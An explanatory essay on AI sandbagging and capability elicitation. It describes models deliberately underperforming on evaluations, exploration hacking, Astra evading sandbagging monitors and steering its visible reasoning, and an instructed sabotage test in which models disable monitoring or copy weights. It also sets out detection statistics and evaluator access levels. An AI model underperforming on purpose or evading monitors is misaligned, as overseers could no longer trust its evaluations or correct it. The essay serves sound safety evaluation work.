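Training can only penalise an answer that falls short of the demonstration or gets a lower reward. If the model can do better than its human demonstrators, imitating them may hide its best work. The essay cites RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did. A model trained to work the way people do might perform worse than one that uses its own methods. Similarly, human graders can't mark down a mediocre answer if they don't know that a better one exists.

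However, people can put far more effort into each training example than the model does. A specialist can spend a week checking or improving something that an agent produced in five minutes. This should work until models are far better than people at the task, which may happen sooner for narrow skills, such as recognising an anonymous writer by style. Where people can't fully check the work, combining demonstrations with rewards can still help, as in the study of training with weak supervision.

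### Does training remove it?

If a model holds back on one training task in 1,000, its average score falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, so training has little to correct. Such rare underperformance hardly matters if the danger depends on average performance, but matters a great deal if a single success is enough to cause harm.

With reinforcement learning, a model could also avoid ever trying its best strategy, so training would have nothing good to reward. Researchers call this exploration hacking. The essay also discusses gradient hacking, in which a model interferes with how training changes its weights, but describes it as speculative and treats ordinary failures, such as too few demonstrations, as the greater concern.

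The main reply is that "don't hold back" is a simple rule, so training should need few examples to teach it, just as a few examples are enough to stop a model from refusing requests. Human overseers can counter exploration hacking by naming a promising strategy, telling the model to try it, and checking that it does.

Experiments with password-locked models mostly support the reply, but fine-tuning recovered little from one of the circuit-broken models. The essay suggests repeating such tests on several different kinds of model organism. But researchers can plant only abilities they already know how to observe, so these tests can't cover an ability that nobody has yet elicited.

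### Can models hold back selectively?

The essay also describes an argument that takes less work and avoids fine-tuning on dangerous tasks. The developer prompts a helpful-only version of the model, one trained to help with every request. That training should remove tendencies that appear on many tasks, such as an aversion to harm. The developer separately argues that the model isn't holding back on only the few tasks that matter most.

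The essay, which cites work from 2024, judged that models of its time were not capable enough to do this, but acknowledged that nobody had studied the question rigorously. Some evidence already contradicted that view. According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues had shown that leading models could underperform on dangerous questions while keeping their general performance. The essay cites their work as evidence that unusual score patterns can make sandbagging easy to detect.

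By September 2026, sandbagging had become harder to detect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to, can underperform on evaluations without alerting even monitors built to detect sandbagging. These monitors are AI systems that look for signs of misbehaviour, partly by reading the model's written reasoning. Astra can also control that reasoning much better than earlier models could. When its reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about how to write it, such as avoiding particular words, in 60.9% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. In one case, Astra answered a history question correctly while its visible reasoning described a quiet room with sunlight on a wooden desk.

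This makes it less likely that an evaluator could catch a sandbagging model by reading its reasoning. An evaluator might still catch one, because OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a hard problem requires inside unrelated text. But a model may need very little reasoning to give a wrong answer on purpose.

A model that can sandbag isn't necessarily inclined to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that these findings come largely from tests in which the company instructed Astra to evade monitoring. The UK's AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. The high rate of underperformance in *Propensities Please* came from a model with planted beliefs about evaluations, so the experiment shows that a model might sandbag but doesn't identify one that already does.

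A developer of a model like Astra therefore has to argue that the model has no tendency to underperform selectively, since the developer can no longer argue that the model is unable to. Tests of this tendency are hard to interpret when the model recognises that it might be in a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at its extra-high reasoning setting and 50.6% at its maximum. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

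### Adaptive testing of an underperforming model

An adaptive test can make a false score look more trustworthy, because its formulas assume that every wrong answer was the model's best attempt. Suppose a model has an ability of 2 but answers every question as a model with an ability of 0 would, and every question has a discrimination of 1.5. The model fails the harder questions, so the test chooses easier ones and stays near a difficulty of 0. After 45 questions, it reports an ability of about 0 with a standard error of 0.2, although the true ability is ten standard errors higher. The model could have solved about 95% of the questions near a difficulty of 0, and the test included few or none near its true ability.

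A cruder model might answer honestly most of the time but fail 30% of the questions on purpose, chosen at random. The program settles at the difficulty *b* where the model gets half its answers right:

0.7 × logistic(1.5(2 − *b*)) = 0.5

This gives *b* ≈ 1.4, so the test's estimate is 0.6 too low. If the model fails 40% on purpose, the estimate settles near 0.9. If it fails 50%, it gets fewer than half its answers right at every difficulty, and the estimate falls slowly for as long as the test runs. In all these cases, the reported standard error keeps shrinking as the model answers more questions, even though the estimate isn't getting closer to the model's true ability.

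A fixed test would also score these models too low. But it would give the cruder model many very easy questions, and the model would fail about 30% of them. An evaluator could use those failures as evidence.

### Patterns of right and wrong answers

Under the logistic model, a model with θ = 0 has a 4.7% chance of failing an item with *b* = −3 and *a* = 1, and the same chance of solving one with *b* = 3 and *a* = 1. If the answers are independent, the chance that it fails the easy item and solves the hard one is 0.047 × 0.047, or about 0.2%. This pattern looks suspicious, because a model that can solve the hard item should find the easy one trivial.

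The 0.2% applies only to two items that the evaluator chose in advance. On a test with 50 easy and 50 hard items, an honest model has an 83% chance of failing at least one easy item and solving at least one hard one. An evaluator who searches the answers for such a pair will usually find one, and so has to judge the full pattern of answers instead.

Person-fit statistics measure how unusual the whole pattern is. The most common one, called l_z, starts from the log-probability of the observed answers:

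l₀ = Σ [ *x* ln *p* + (1 − *x*) ln(1 − *p*) ]

Here *x* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *p* is the chance of a right answer at the model's estimated ability. The evaluator subtracts the average value E that honest models of that ability would get, and divides by the standard deviation:

l_z = (l₀ − E) / √V, where V = Σ *p*(1 − *p*)[ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))]²

A strongly negative l_z means the answers are surprising for a model of that ability. In the following example, two imaginary models take a test with five items at *b* = −3 and five at *b* = 3.

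| | Easy items solved | Hard items solved | Score | Estimated ability | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 50% | 0 | 0.7 |
| Model D | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 50% | 0 | −5.2 |

The scores and estimated abilities are the same, but model D's answers are far less likely to come from an ordinary model with an ability of 0.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the method on 196 harmful requests from HarmBench. They counted a refusal as the right answer and defined sandbagging as behaving more cautiously than usual because the instructions mention an evaluation. With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models, the method caught 90% of the runs in which a model was extra cautious only in its weakest category of harm, and 97% of those in which a trigger phrase caused the caution. It caught only 35% of the runs in which a model was extra cautious on every item, because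 the answers then resembled those of a generally stricter model.

Comparing the model's result on a new 40-item test with its earlier ability estimate caught 84% of these uniform cases. The two checks together caught 94% to 97% of runs of every type. But a developer testing a new model for a dangerous skill has no earlier honest result to compare with. The experiment also tested refusals rather than skills. Its models were following simple instructions, and none had been trained to evade the checks.

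### Uneven skills and imitation

An honest model can have a strange pattern of answers because the person-fit statistic l_z assumes that the test measures a single ability. A model trained heavily on mathematics might solve hard algebra problems but fail easy history questions, so a test that mixes the two would give it a very negative l_z. Wrong answer keys have a similar effect, because a strong model's correct answers to easy questions are marked wrong. An evaluator can check for these problems by calculating person-fit separately for each subject and reading the questions that produced the most surprising answers.

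A normal pattern is equally weak evidence that a model is honest. A strong model can imitate a weaker one by solving every question below a chosen difficulty and failing most of those above it, which gives an ordinary l_z. This requires a rough idea of which questions a weaker model would find hard, which the strong model may have. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) trains model organisms to do something similar. They look for security flaws in programs and are meant to withhold the ones that are hard to find. To a reviewer who can't find those flaws, such a model looks less skilled than it is.

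A multiple-choice score far below chance is another clue that poor performance is deliberate. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this idea from neuropsychology, where clinicians use it to detect patients who exaggerate memory loss. Someone who guesses on 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right. The chance of getting 12 or fewer is about one in a thousand, so a person who does has probably recognised the right answers and avoided them.

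*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* found that small language models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A model that always picks option A gets about 25% if the correct answers are evenly spread across four options, which looks like ignorance. The preference for one position is a clue that the model is underperforming deliberately, and evaluators can look for it by shuffling the options. But the paper acknowledges that a sophisticated model could imitate both the accuracy and the spread of answers of a weaker one.

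Adaptive tests remove most of this evidence because they choose items on which the model has about a 50% chance of success. If the chance were exactly 50% on every item, every pattern of answers would be equally likely and V would be zero, so l_z couldn't be calculated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues evaluated adaptive testing and sandbagging detection in separate experiments, so their results don't show how well the two work together.

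An evaluator could check an ability estimate by adding questions that should be far too easy for the model. In the example of the model that fails 30% of questions on purpose, the adaptive test estimates its ability at 1.4. On ten extra questions two units below that, an honest model with this ability would fail three or more only about 1% of the time, while the underperforming model would do so about 65% of the time. The extra questions add little precision to the estimate, and they would not catch a model that consistently imitates a weaker one.

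### Safety margins

A developer who can't fully remove underperformance can allow for it with a safety margin. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* accepts imperfect elicitation if the margin covers the difference between the model's measured and actual capability. A commenter on the forum post *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* describes one way to set the margin. Evaluators predict a range for the model's capability, and the developer treats the model as dangerous if the 95% upper limit of that range crosses the threshold. The commenter considers such predictions achievable, unlike a strict guarantee that no future technique will elicit more capability.

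Suppose a developer's threshold is 60% and the model solves 40 of 100 test tasks. If the only uncertainty is sampling error, the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 48%, and the model passes. Now suppose that past models gained an average of 12 points from later improvements in prompts and harnesses, with a standard deviation of 8. The central prediction becomes 52%, the combined standard deviation is about 9.4 points, and the upper limit is

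52 + 1.645 × 9.4 ≈ 67%

The developer should then add the stricter safeguards, although the measured score is 20 points below the threshold.

The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of future gains, which SaferAI's researchers found they could not forecast from the existing data. It also assumes that the new model's gap resembles past gaps. A model that deliberately underperforms can leave a gap of any size, so a margin based on models that didn't do this doesn't protect against it. The developer still needs evidence that the new model isn't deliberately underperforming.

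### What two system cards report

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document reporting safety test results, Anthropic describes testing whether the model could run an online influence campaign on its own. The fully trained model refused, so testing it alone would have shown little about its ability. Anthropic also tested a helpful-only version, which remained well below the capability needed. That result makes refusal an unlikely explanation for the low score, but by itself it doesn't rule out a weak harness or deliberate underperformance on this particular test.

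OpenAI's card for Astra describes an attempt to elicit sabotage. Evaluators gave Astra a real programming task in a copy of the company's systems and a secret task, such as disabling monitoring or copying protected weights, and told it to avoid detection. They also varied how much it reasoned, and in one version gave it step-by-step instructions for the sabotage. Astra sometimes evaded monitors given only its reasoning, but a specialised monitor also given its actions caught nearly every successful sabotage.

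This is generalization-bounding elicitation, because the instructed model stands in for one that might sabotage the company of its own accord. The low rate of evasion is reassuring only if Astra was trying its best. OpenAI can't assume that it was, because the company also found that Astra can underperform undetected when told to. The card also acknowledges that an observer who sees only a model's actions can't tell conclusively whether it performed badly on purpose.

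OpenAI concluded that Astra's hacking ability had reached the company's highest risk level, Critical, so no such argument is necessary there. A success shows that a model has the ability, even if the elicitation was poor.

Developers can also search for signs of underperformance after the tests. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's description of such a check from earlier in 2026. The company drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its tests of dangerous capabilities, including some from a helpful-only version of the model, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 look for refusals, deliberate mistakes and low effort. If a perfect grader found no cases in the sample, the true rate would probably be below 0.3%. But if a model deliberately underperformed in one transcript out of 2,000, a sample of 1,000 would contain no such transcript about 60% of the time. A grader may also miss a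 deliberate mistake that looks like an honest one. thezvi doubts that developers can count on future models' reasoning to reveal plans to underperform.

### Access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can check a developer's argument only if they have enough access to the model. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access and matches each to a standard mentioned in the code. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

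| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information | Time | Standard in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, written reasoning, helpful-only versions, safety filters switched off | Standing instructions, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, probabilities of output tokens | Detailed description of the internal test methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
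| AL3 | Internal signals, fine-tuning with the evaluator's own training objective | Full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

The levels determine which arguments an evaluator can test. With AL1, evaluators can prompt a helpful-only model and read its reasoning, which is enough to rule out most refusals. But they can't fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, so they must rely on the developer for evidence that training would have removed any underperformance. AL2 lets them collect that evidence themselves, which could matter a great deal because Hofstätter and colleagues found that only fine-tuning recovered the hidden programming ability of their more resistant models. AL3 adds probes and steering, which may help detect sandbagging but can also give misleading results, as in the auditing game.

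Time is often the tightest limit on evaluators. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning on two of those days. In a few days, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they usually can't build a new harness or repeat a test that went wrong. Longer access can delay a release, and the developer may change the model in the meantime, so that evaluators test a different version from the one released.

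Deeper access also carries security risks. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model could create a dangerous version of it, and one who sees token probabilities may be able to work out details of its design. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and controlling evaluators' access. They consider AL2 clearly feasible today and believe no outside evaluator has yet tried AL3 on a closed model. They based the levels on public information and acknowledge that people can reasonably disagree about what the code requires.
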